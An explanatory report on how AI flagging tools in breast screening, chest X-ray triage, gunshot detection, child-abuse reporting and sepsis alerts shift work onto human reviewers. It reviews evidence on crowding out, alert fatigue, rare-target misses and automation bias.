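A programme could also keep both radiologists and add AI as a further check. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a study that did this with 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area of Scotland. Two radiologists read each scan as usual, without seeing the AI's result. If they cleared a scan that the AI had flagged for recall, a panel of two or three senior readers looked at it again.

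The AI flagged 1,345 scans in this way, or 12.4%. The panel recalled 55 of the women, and 11 had cancer, on top of the 106 that ordinary screening had found. That is 122 flags and five recalls for each extra cancer. Human arbitration without AI had already missed four of the 11.

The researchers also ran the AI in the background on every scan and used the results to model other arrangements. In the most useful one, the AI replaces the second reader only when it agrees with the first reader that the woman does not need a recall. The second reader reads all other scans as usual.

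| Arrangement | Cancers found | Recalls | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags go to an extra reading (live) | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| AI replaces some second readings (modelled) | unchanged | −12.2% | −37% |
| Both together (partly modelled) | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |

All changes are relative to ordinary double reading. The extra reading finds more cancers but increases work and recalls, as the older American software did. Replacing second readings reduces work, and it also reduces recalls because a second reader working alone sometimes raises a false alarm on a clear scan. It lost no cancers because the AI had flagged every one that only the second reader caught. The combined version saves time on scans that the AI and the first reader both consider normal, and uses part of that time to review scans on which the AI disagrees with two human readers.

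Panel review uses readers' time far better than second reading does. Most panel reviews (63%) took under 30 seconds. Taking the midpoint of each time band gives about 12 hours of panel time in total, or two to three hours of staff time for each cancer found. At 59 seconds a scan, the 2,300 second readings behind each extra cancer in the older pooled analysis would take about 37 hours. The two figures come from different programmes, but the gap is large enough that even sizeable errors in the estimates would not close it.

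At a stricter threshold, the AI would have sent 896 scans to the panel instead of 1,345, with 45 recalls instead of 55, and would have found ten of the 11 cancers. The less strict threshold therefore added 449 scans for review and ten recalls, and found one more cancer. For over half the women the panel decided not to recall, comparison with an earlier mammogram showed no notable change. The AI did not use earlier mammograms, so software that did might avoid many of these flags.

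GEMINI is weaker evidence than MASAI on workload because its reductions come from a model that assumes radiologists would read the same way under the new arrangement. A first reader who knows that nobody else will check a scan might become more careful or recall more women. However, MASAI's radiologists read most scans alone and their false alarms barely rose, which supports the assumption. Some of GEMINI's researchers worked for the AI's supplier, although the Scottish team ran the analysis where the company had no access. The interval cancers among the women in GEMINI are not yet known.

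### Whether the work moves to arbitration

Someone still has to settle disagreements, and the reported savings depend on how a programme counts that work. The 31% saving in GEMINI is based on one person reviewing each extra flag. It falls to 25% with two people and 19% with three. The real panel had two or three members, so the lower figures describe the service as it ran. For the same reason, the live extra reading added about 12% to 18% to the number of readings, rather than 6%.

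The panel also had only five members, each with at least five years' experience, whereas in ordinary double reading an inexperienced reader can work alongside an experienced one. A programme that saves junior readers' time but adds to the work of its few senior readers could have a longer queue despite doing fewer readings.

Lång and colleagues feared that radiologists reading alone in MASAI would send more scans to consensus meetings out of anxiety. There were 2,023 meetings with AI and 1,958 without, so almost none of the work moved there. The 44% reduction in readings already accounts for the meetings, because the reported totals include readings made there. Meetings did grow as a share of all readings, from under 4% to nearly 7%.

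### Differences between national programmes

AI's effect on recalls varies widely between screening programmes. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review that pooled six studies, reports that recalls fell by 20% in a Danish programme and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. The average change was a 5% fall, well within the range of chance. The review attributes the differences to where each programme set the threshold and how it settled disagreements. It did not pool the workload savings, because a programme largely determines its saving when it sets the threshold.

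Programmes also start with different recall rates. The rate was 1.9% in Sweden's comparison group and 4.5% in GEMINI's. Records from one Californian centre, used in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026), imply a rate of 8.7%. That centre made about 14 recalls for each cancer found, compared with four in Sweden. A country that recalls many healthy women has more to gain from AI that rules out false alarms.

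American clinics usually have no second reading to drop, but they could let AI rule out low-risk scans so that nobody reads them. Bernstein and colleagues simulated this on 114,229 past mammograms. Ruling out the lowest-risk 36% would have missed 30 cancers that radiologists had caught. To make up for this, radiologists would need to find 30 of the 129 cancers they had missed among the other scans. If only 31% of those 129 were visible, as in the Swiss review, they would have to find three-quarters of the visible ones.

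Ruling out 75% of scans loses 141 cancers, and the remaining scans contain only 66 that radiologists had missed, so even reading those perfectly could not make up the loss. MASAI kept one human reader for every scan, so its results do not support leaving 75% of scans unread by humans.

An AI's threshold may not carry over from one place to another, or even from one year to the next. In GEMINI, the AI recommended recalling 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in an earlier test at the same site, possibly because of new software on the mammography machines. Researchers who tried Google's system at 12 British sites also had to reset its threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. An increase of one or two percentage points creates a lot of extra work for a five-member panel.

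Figures for sensitivity are even harder to compare. In the British study of Google's system, the first reader had a sensitivity of 43.7%, while Sweden's comparison group had 73.8%. This does not show that British radiologists are worse, since the British researchers followed women for 39 months, which gives many more cancers time to appear and count as misses, and measured one reader rather than two.

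### Cancers that no reader can see

Better software may do little for the interval cancers that leave no visible trace. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%.

A high score does not always help the radiologist either, because the AI may have marked the wrong place. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* covers 46 interval cancers, and the AI marked the right place in 16 of them and the wrong place in 11. A radiologist who checks the wrong place and finds nothing may well read the scan as normal.

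Another option is to use the AI score to choose women for a more sensitive test. The Swedish trial ScreenTrustMRI invited women whose AI scores were in the top 6.9% after radiologists had judged their mammograms normal, and randomly assigned them to have an MRI scan or not. The main measure, described in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, counts interval cancers, invasive tumours over 15 mm and cancers that have reached the lymph nodes. Unlike sensitivity, it does not improve when doctors find harmless cancers.

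*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among the women who had an MRI. This is much stronger evidence of fewer late diagnoses than MASAI provides, although it applies only to a small group at high risk. This approach also requires an MRI for each of these women, and hospitals are short of staff qualified to perform the scans.

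## Whether the delay lies in finding cases or in acting on them

In the Swedish MRI trial, an AI score could help because the researchers offered MRI scans to women it picked out. Most organisations do not add capacity at the next step. Software checks every X-ray, every loud bang in a neighbourhood or every file that users upload, and the same number of CT scanners, patrol cars or detectives must handle the results. People then get help sooner only if the delay was in finding cases.

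### Faster reports on chest X-rays

Doctors diagnose nearly three-quarters of lung cancers late, at stage 3 or 4, according to ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023), the registry entry for a British trial called LungIMPACT. A chest X-ray is often the first test to suggest the disease. The researchers hoped that using AI to move suspicious X-rays to the front of the reporting queue would make the later steps happen sooner too.

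In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Nature Medicine, March 2026), Woznitza, Smith and colleagues analysed 93,326 X-rays that family doctors had requested at five NHS trusts in England. They randomised days instead of patients. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, an interview study that ran alongside the trial, explains that on some weekdays the AI moved X-rays with suspicious findings up the list for an immediate report. On the others, radiologists worked through the list as usual. Radiologists could see the AI's marks on the images in both groups, according to ReachMD's *AI Chest X-Ray Prioritization Did Not Shorten Lung Cancer Pathway* (2026), so the trial tested only the effect of changing the order.

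| Median time from X-ray to | With AI priority | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| Urgent referral for suspected lung cancer | 14 days | 15 days |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Reports came 13 hours sooner, but the differences at later steps could all easily be due to chance. The cancers were at similar stages in both groups. The time to CT is longer than the time to diagnosis because it covers all 13,347 people who had a CT scan, while only 558 people had lung cancer. Some of those scans had nothing to do with the X-ray, so the CT figures are a rough measure. But among people scanned within 14 days, the median time to CT was eight days in both groups.

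Much of the explanation is that reporting took up little of the wait. Without AI priority, the report took 47 hours of the 46-day wait for a diagnosis, or about 4%. Even instant reports would have saved only two days, and the 13 hours that AI priority saved were about 1% of the wait. The trial was too small to detect a gain of that size. Its 95% confidence interval for the time to diagnosis runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer. Some patients may therefore have been diagnosed 13 hours sooner, but they would hardly have noticed the difference.

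The time saved may also have been lost in the wait for a CT scan. If every request reaches a full CT department half a day earlier, the department still scans the same number of people each day, so the wait for a scan grows by about as much as the wait for a report shrank. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, said the bottleneck was in the steps after the report: "telling the patient, the CT appointment, the clinic slot, the multidisciplinary meeting". The NHS standard is a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer* reports that only 477 scans in the trial met it, fewer than the number of people who turned out to have lung cancer.

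For some patients, though, the delay did lie in finding the cancer. When the AI and the radiologist both judged the X-ray abnormal, the median time to diagnosis was 38 days. In 53 cases the AI flagged the X-ray but the radiologist's report did not mention an abnormality, and those patients waited a median of 106 days. When both judged the X-ray normal, the median was 177 days. Fainter tumours, which are harder to diagnose at any stage, probably explain part of the gap between 38 and 106 days. But these 53 people were nearly a tenth of those with cancer, and many could have been diagnosed weeks earlier if someone had acted on the flag, whereas reordering the queue could save each patient half a day at most.

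Acting on such flags would take a lot of work. The AI and the radiologist disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, or 30% of the total. Expert reviewers found something actionable in 6,750 of these, or 7% of all the X-rays. The figure was 0.1% in the Dutch study that rechecked signed reports, so "actionable" must cover many smaller findings here. Some of the disagreements may be findings that the radiologist reported and the AI missed. A hospital that reviewed all the disagreements to catch the 53 cancers would review about 530 X-rays per cancer.

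Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use AI to reorder X-rays in this setting. They want a flag to trigger a CT booking, a clinical review and a referral before the patient leaves the department. This would address the delay in acting on cases, but it would need more CT capacity, and the trial did not test it.

LungIMPACT is strong evidence because it was large and randomised, but it covers one AI product and one kind of request, in a health service with long waits after the report. Reordering cases could matter more for strokes.

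### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

ShotSpotter, Chicago's network of gunfire microphones, added new cases to the queue, which LungIMPACT did not. Researchers who studied Washington and Oakland estimated that only about 12% of gunfire leads to a 911 call. A system that detects the rest succeeds at finding cases, and police then have to decide what to do about them.

Chicago gave each alert the same top priority as a 911 call about an immediate threat to life. Officers had to search the area within 25 metres of the location for victims, witnesses and evidence, which took about 20 minutes. The system sent about 70 alerts a day and roughly doubled the number of gunfire reports officers had to attend. With three or more officers at a typical alert, this took about 75 hours of police time a day, not counting travel.

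Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, measured how response times changed for everyone else who called 911. Twelve of the city's 22 police districts received the system one after another between January 2017 and May 2018, and ten never did. The researchers compared the change in each district after its sensors went live with the change over the same period in districts without sensors. This removes the effects of anything that affected the whole city, such as the pandemic. The comparison is valid only if the two sets of districts would otherwise have followed the same trend, and they showed little sign of diverging in the year before installation.

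For urgent calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, officers arrived 13% later, and the probability of an arrest fell by 9%. An earlier draft by Topper and Ferrazares (2024), which covered nearly 3.6 million urgent calls of all kinds, found that dispatch took 23% longer, an increase of 64 seconds on an average of 4.7 minutes. Officers arrived 104 seconds later, on an average of 12.9 minutes.

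Only about 3% of urgent calls end in an arrest, so a 9% fall means roughly three fewer arrests per 1,000 calls. In the draft, the whole decline came from calls that had nothing to do with guns. Officers also recorded more often that they had found nobody at the scene, as expected if they arrived too late. Police reached medical emergencies 69 seconds later, and ambulance crews may have to wait for them if the scene is unsafe.

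Dispatch was 27% slower on days when a district had fewer officers than usual and 14% slower on better-staffed days. Officers arrived nearly three minutes later on the evening shift, when alerts were common, but almost no later on the morning and early afternoon shift, when alerts were rare. Each extra alert in a district added about six seconds to that day's average dispatch time and eight seconds to the average arrival time. These patterns suggest that the alerts took officers away from calls.

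The size of the effect is harder to explain. Seventy-five hours a day across 12 districts is about six hours per district, or roughly 0.5% of the hours that officers in a district work. That could still slow dispatch by more than a fifth, because many officers on duty are not waiting for calls, the alerts came mostly in the evening and at night, and waits grow steeply once the officers who do take calls are nearly always busy. But at six seconds per alert, a typical day with six alerts accounts for only 36 of the 64 seconds. The rest could come from something else that changed in the same districts at about the same time. Topper and Ferrazares checked two such changes, new data centres for police analysts and body-worn cameras, and neither made much difference to the results.

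Two other weaknesses leave the size of the effect less certain than its direction. About 45% of arrival times are missing, probably because officers did not report reaching the scene, though dispatch times are complete. When the researchers left out the ten districts that never had sensors, the delays remained, but the estimates were too imprecise to be conclusive.

### What the alerts gained

*I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City* (Piza, 2024) reports that ShotSpotter alerts in Kansas City came an average of 93 seconds before the first 911 call about the same incident. That cut nearly 12% from the combined time that police and ambulances took to respond and get a victim to hospital. Officers in both cities also stopped their cars closer to the reported location of the gunfire when responding to an alert.

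This doesn't conflict with the delays in Chicago, because those delays apply to calls about things other than gunfire. The 93 seconds apply only to gunfire that somebody phones in. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *ShotSpotter Evaluation* (2024), a study of a one-year pilot in Durham, North Carolina, found that 57% of the 1,447 gunfire notifications were alerts with no 911 call, 28% were calls with no alert, and 15% were both. Most alerts therefore gave the police a job they would not otherwise have had.

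A Chicago district with sensors received about six alerts and some 70 urgent 911 calls a day. By a rough calculation, responding 93 seconds faster to every alert would save about nine minutes a day in total, while delaying every call by 104 seconds would add about two hours. But a second matters far more to someone who is bleeding than to someone reporting a suspicious person, which Chicago also counts as an urgent call. And when nobody phones, an alert may be the only reason help comes.

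The benefits should therefore show up in outcomes for victims and cases. Piza found that police in Chicago and Kansas City recovered more guns but did not solve a larger share of shootings, and the number of people shot did not fall. Topper and Ferrazares also found no significant change in gun arrests, solved gun crimes or gun victims. In Kansas City, officers were 15% more likely to find no evidence of gunfire after an alert than after a 911 call, although this does not rule out gunfire, since revolvers do not eject shell casings.

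The best argument for the system is an estimate by the University of Chicago Crime Lab that it saved about 85 lives a year in Chicago. The researchers compared shootings on either side of the boundaries between districts with and without sensors. About 17% of victims died overall, and the death rate was about four percentage points lower where there were sensors. They put the chance that the benefit was real at roughly three in four, and published the analysis as a newspaper opinion piece. If the estimate is right, the alerts could well be worth the delay to other callers. But cutting the death rate by about a quarter should have led to noticeably fewer fatal shootings, and Piza did not find this in Chicago.

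### After Chicago switched the sensors off

Chicago ended its ShotSpotter contract in September 2024, which made it possible to see whether response times recovered. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* compared response times for urgent calls that did not involve gunshots in the six months before and after the switch-off. They fell by 4.2 minutes in areas that had had sensors, about twice the improvement elsewhere.

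SoundThinking, the company that makes ShotSpotter, published a long rebuttal by its chief executive, Ralph Clark, SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*. His objections vary in strength:

- Response times also fell by about two minutes in areas that never had sensors. This is correct, so the most that the switch-off could explain is the difference of 2.2 minutes.

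- The "before" period was mostly summer and the "after" period mostly winter, when there is less crime. This is a serious problem. SoundThinking's reading of the monthly data is that areas with sensors were already slower than the rest in summer, and the difference did not clearly reverse until December, three months after the switch-off.

- The analysis left out calls about gunshots. That matters if the question is whether ShotSpotter is worth having, because those are the calls it is meant to help with. It matters much less for crowding out, which is a claim about the other calls.

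- Areas with sensors have far more crime than the areas used for comparison. This is a fair point, and it applies to any simple comparison of the two.

- The project published no statistical tests and no account of its method, and nobody reviewed the work before publication.

The project's site also compares the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025, which controls for seasonal differences. SoundThinking had predicted that a year-on-year comparison would show almost no effect, but response times improved by 2.36 minutes in areas that had had sensors and 1.10 minutes elsewhere, a difference of about 76 seconds. However, violent crime also fell by 11% in the areas that had had sensors, which would have freed officers even if the alerts had continued.

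This comparison would be weak evidence on its own. It is stronger alongside the rollout study, because response times got worse when the alerts started and improved by a similar amount when they stopped. If something else slowed the police in 2017 and 2018, its effect would have to have reversed around the time the alerts were switched off.

SoundThinking also lists six studies that found faster responses with ShotSpotter. According to the company's summaries, they measure how quickly police reach gunfire or gunshot victims. In Chicago, police took longer to reach other callers. Extra alerts can also cancel out the faster response to gunfire. *Gunshot Detection Technology Time Savings and Spatial Precision* (Piza, Hatten and colleagues, 2023) describes two evaluations of the same system in St. Louis. The first found faster responses to gunfire. The second found no significant difference,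 after the number of reported gunfire incidents had risen by 80%.

### Reports of child abuse from online platforms

American technology companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material on their platforms when they become aware of it. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives the reports through its CyberTipline and passes them to the police. At the New Mexico trial in February 2026, investigators testified that many of Meta's reports were useless, and Meta's head of child safety policy responded that the large number was due to federal law.

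The REPORT Act of 2024 now requires companies to report the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking in the same way as abuse images. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* shows that enticement reports rose by 158% in 2025, to 1.4 million, and trafficking reports by 323%. NCMEC regards the rise in trafficking reports as a more realistic picture of crimes that companies used to leave unreported. The law may also encourage defensive reporting. Both probably contribute to the rise, but the totals don't show how much. More than 800 of the enticement reports involved an offender who travelled to meet a child, so the cases that most need a quick response are a tiny fraction of the total.

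Meta's defence is partly convincing, because a company that must report more will send more reports. But the law does not explain why a report would lack useful information. NCMEC names 12 companies whose reports mostly lacked enough information to work out where the offence took place, and Meta is not among them. Its reports can usually reach the right police force, so the investigators were presumably complaining about what the reports contained.

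NCMEC's figures for 2025 show how many reports reached each stage:

| Stage | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reports received | 21.3 million |
| Reports referred to police with enough information to act on | more than 18.8 million |
| Reports classed as informational (too little information, or widely shared images) | more than 4.5 million |
| Reports traced to a US state | 1.9 million |
| Reports escalated as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger | more than 53,000 |
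| Cases that police opened | no figure in the report |

The referred and informational reports add up to more than the total received, so they cannot be given as shares of that total. The last row matters most. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns that report numbers do not measure how many cases police open or investigate. Just the reports traced to a US state come to about 5,200 a day, and the task forces that receive them also have other work.

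Amazon's reports are an extreme example of unusable flags. Its AI division checked training datasets and sent more than 1.1 million reports of possible abuse images, about one in 20 of all reports NCMEC received. None named a suspect or a place, according to The Washington Times (2026), and NCMEC told the Senate that police could act on none of them. The checks may still have been worthwhile if they kept abuse images out of the AI's training.

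NCMEC's software recognises images that its staff have already labelled, so that staff can concentrate on new ones. Fewer than half of the images and only 28% of the videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique. Staff and software also pick out the urgent reports, about one in 400. This sorting probably protects the next stage from the worst effects of the volume, but it can't add information that a company left out.

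In a letter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, NCMEC wrote that millions of reports lack basic information, which leaves offenders free and wastes scarce police resources. NCMEC is claiming that poor reports crowd out other police work, and it is the organisation best placed to see the reports. But it doesn't investigate the cases itself, and neither its letter nor the testimony in New Mexico measures what officers would have done with the time they spent on poor reports. Researchers could use the change in the law to test the claim by comparing police task forces whose reports grew a lot after 2024 with those whose reports grew less, and checking whether the first group became slower to open urgent cases.

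Part of the problem was easy to fix at the source. Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, demanded explanations from eight companies that had sent 81% of the 2025 reports, according to The Record's *Senator launches inquiry into tech giants*. NCMEC later told him that the companies' reports had "significantly improved" and that police could act on more of them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Police did not need more staff for this to help, but nobody has published how many more cases it led to. Meta counted reports in its reply to Grassley, more than 2.6 million in one quarter, according to the committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire*.

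### How well each case shows diverted attention

| | What the next stage received | Effect on other people | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | The same X-rays, in a different order | No measured delay or gain in diagnosis | Strong: a randomised trial of 93,326 X-rays, though too small to detect a gain of a day |
| Gunshot alerts, rollout | About 70 extra urgent jobs a day | Officers sent 22% later to other urgent calls, with 9% fewer arrests | Fairly strong on direction, weaker on size |
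| Gunshot alerts, switch-off | The extra jobs stopped | Response times improved by about 76 seconds more than elsewhere | Weak alone: no statistical tests, and crime was falling |
| Child abuse reports | 21.3 million reports in 2025 | Unknown | Weak: testimony and letters, with no comparison |

Only the gunshot alerts provide a field measurement of crowding out. In that case, the alerts went straight to the front of the queue, which may explain much of the harm. Durham instead ranked gunshot alerts at its second priority level, the same as household alarms, and they increased the number of responses at that level by only about 2%. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* reports that the median response time to 911 notifications in the pilot area fell by 1.2 minutes relative to the rest of the city.

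Durham's alerts were not obviously better than Chicago's. Alerts without a 911 call led to 71 extra incidents in which police collected shell casings or other evidence. That is about 9% of such alerts, close to the 9.1% that Chicago's inspector general found. They also led to seven extra incidents with an arrest, about one for every 118 alerts. But Durham had only about three alerts a day, compared with 70 in Chicago, and its officers could deal with more serious emergencies first.

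The Manhattan Institute's *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* also concludes that alerts usually take up little of officers' time, but that the burden is greatest in cities short of staff, which need to rank alerts carefully against other urgent calls. Topper and Ferrazares estimate that Chicago would have needed 36% more officers to offset the delay in arrivals. Lowering the priority of alerts with no 911 call would have been far cheaper, but some gunshot victims whom nobody had called about would have waited longer for help.

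## Whether people still check flags carefully when most are false

Chicago's police went to every gunshot alert, but reviewers might check each flag less closely when most are false. If staff fixed 60% of the errors in the cases they open, instead of 80%, the benefit office would correct about 1,000 errors with the looser AI instead of 1,327.

People use the term "alert fatigue" for several problems with different causes. Reviewers may have too little time for each case, or respond less to alarms that are usually false. They may overlook real errors because these are rare. They may also accept the AI's verdict without checking it, which is nearly the opposite of ignoring its alarms.

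### Less time for each case

The best evidence on time comes from American patent examiners and predates modern AI. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. An examiner spends about 19 hours on an application, and each step up the pay scale cuts the time allowed by 10% to 15%. Because some promotions raise pay without changing the hours, and supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, the researchers could separate the effect of time from the effects of seniority and case difficulty.

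When examiners' hours per application fell by about half, the share of applications they granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points, from roughly two-thirds. They searched less for earlier inventions and rejected fewer applications as obvious, a rejection that takes especially long because the examiner has to piece together several older documents. The extra patents seem to have been weaker, since their inventors were less likely to win matching patents from the European and Japanese offices, which put more resources into each application.

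The errors went in this direction because American law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to reject it has to grant it. Time pressure probably pushes reviewers elsewhere towards whichever decision needs the least justification. Hurried benefit staff would tend to leave a payment as it is, while analysts at a bank that reports whatever it cannot verify would tend to file more reports. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar rule. Reviewers had ten minutes to check each request for a court judgment, and any legal requirement they had not reached by then counted as satisfied.

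Evidence on fraud analysts is much thinner. *PixSim* (2026) simulates fraud on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, and the analysts who review its alerts. It assumes a median review time of six minutes, for which it found no public source. It also assumes that analysts stop 85% of the fraudulent payments they review when a criminal has taken over the account, but only 55% when the criminal has tricked the customer into paying. If the 55% guess is about right, an analyst who reviewed every alert would still miss nearly half of these scams, because the customer did authorise the payment.

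### Discounting alarms that are usually false

Often, very few of the sepsis warnings in hospitals are correct. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, published in 2026, tested a widely used model that recalculates each patient's risk throughout a hospital stay. When each stay was counted once, 14.5% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. When each risk score was counted separately, only about 4% of the alerts were correct, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Nurses would see a rate close to the lower figure if the hospital repeated the alert every time the score was high.

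*Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* found that the software at one hospital flagged 34.3% of the children, while 5.9% had confirmed sepsis. The alerts were no better than chance at telling which children had it, so clinicians would have lost nothing by ignoring them. But clinicians suspected sepsis in only 1.8% of the children, so many cases went unsuspected and a better alert could have helped.

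Hospital staff say they discount sepsis warnings. Many trainee doctors found them disruptive and unhelpful, according to *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of studies of professionals' views, lists frequent false alerts among their reasons for distrusting the warnings. However, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of systems in emergency departments, found that machine-learning warnings led to faster treatment in trials, and that patients had shorter stays and fewer deaths.

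Radiologists have similar complaints about software that marks suspected bleeding on brain scans. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely for a national practice. Only 12 thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and 22 agreed that the time spent on them outweighed the benefits. Many attributed the false alarms to harmless calcium deposits and image artefacts.

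Only two of the 65 radiologists surveyed trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, whereas 33 trusted it when it agreed. This is discouraging because a flag can prevent a missed bleed only if it changes the radiologist's mind. But a radiologist can distrust a flag without ignoring it. Twenty-three thought the AI made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift, and 20 said frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure behavior.

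Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. Four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was sometimes an AI and sometimes another radiologist, and the second readers knew which in only half of the cases. The odds that they would correct a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. They also dismissed 13 correct flags from the AI and, by the study's counts, none from a human. Their greater scepticism towards the AI therefore removed many false alarms but also caused them to miss some cancers.

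In a British study of AI as a second reader, the AI flagged some mammograms from women who later turned out to have cancer, but the radiologists who settled disagreements between readers overruled it. The AI had marked the right place in about half of these cases, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*.

### Missing errors because they are rare

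People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment that first drew attention to this, in which participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 breast specialists at an American hospital over nine months. This raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, and nobody reported noticing. The specialists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 scans in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work.

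The two settings differed in other ways besides how common cancer was. But radiologists would normally take more care with real patients than in an experiment, which should have narrowed the gap.

Such misses could have two causes. People may become worse at telling targets from harmless items, or they may stay just as good at it but demand stronger evidence before saying yes. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate the two. When targets were rare, people demanded much stronger evidence (a standardised effect of 1.80, which is very large), while their ability to tell targets apart barely changed (0.13, within the range of chance). The true effect on evidence demanded is probably smaller than 1.80, because small studies reported larger effects than big ones. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical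 Image Reading*, however, found no rise in misses for rare lesions, possibly because its task was fairly easy.

Flagging makes errors more common among the cases people open. In the benefit office, 0.5% of all claims contain an error, compared with 8.3% of those the looser AI flags, so the rare-target effect should be weaker for someone checking flags than for someone checking claims at random. However, 8.3% is still low by the standards of these experiments. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Only 0.05% of the claims the looser AI leaves unflagged contain an error, so a person checking those would have even less reason to expect one.

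Pointing to the suspicious spot does not remove the problem either. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe earlier experiments in which people who only had to pick the item that looked most like the target found rare targets just as well as common ones. When they also had to decide whether the item was a target, they again missed rare targets more often. A reviewer with an AI flag is in much the same position, because the software has already picked the candidate and the reviewer has to accept or reject it.

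### Accepting the AI's verdict

People can also trust the AI too much, a tendency that researchers call automation bias. In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with category ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

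| Radiologists | AI's rating right | AI's rating wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Some of this gap is the help that correct ratings gave, so the harm compared with having no AI at all would be smaller.

Unflagged cases make up most of any population, so the most relevant test for blanket review is whether readers still find cancers that the AI does not mark. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten experienced readers from Britain's screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The researchers chose 14 scans with cancers that the AI had missed. On these, the median reader's sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

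Eye tracking showed that when readers had the AI, their gaze settled on these scans less often (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47) and for slightly shorter periods. Those changes look too small to explain a fall of 32 points. Some readers may have looked straight at the cancer and judged it harmless because the AI had not marked it.

False flags did less harm. On 14 healthy scans that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. The software showed a mark for any score of 10 or more out of 100, so a low score may have reassured them. They were also seeing the scans for a second time, which may have helped.

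*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that inexperienced readers rated 63% of healthy brain scans as normal without AI, but only 23% when the AI had falsely flagged an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal in both cases.

A reviewer can also judge a case correctly and still act on the AI's mistake. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, published in October 2026, trainee radiologists who had categorized a breast scan correctly changed their plan for the patient to match a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of cases.

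All these experiments included far more AI mistakes than a working system would make. A useful AI can reduce total errors even if people follow some of its bad advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, X-ray readers' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, the readers would be more accurate overall with any AI that was right more than about 26% of the time. For students, whose accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, the threshold is about 42%.

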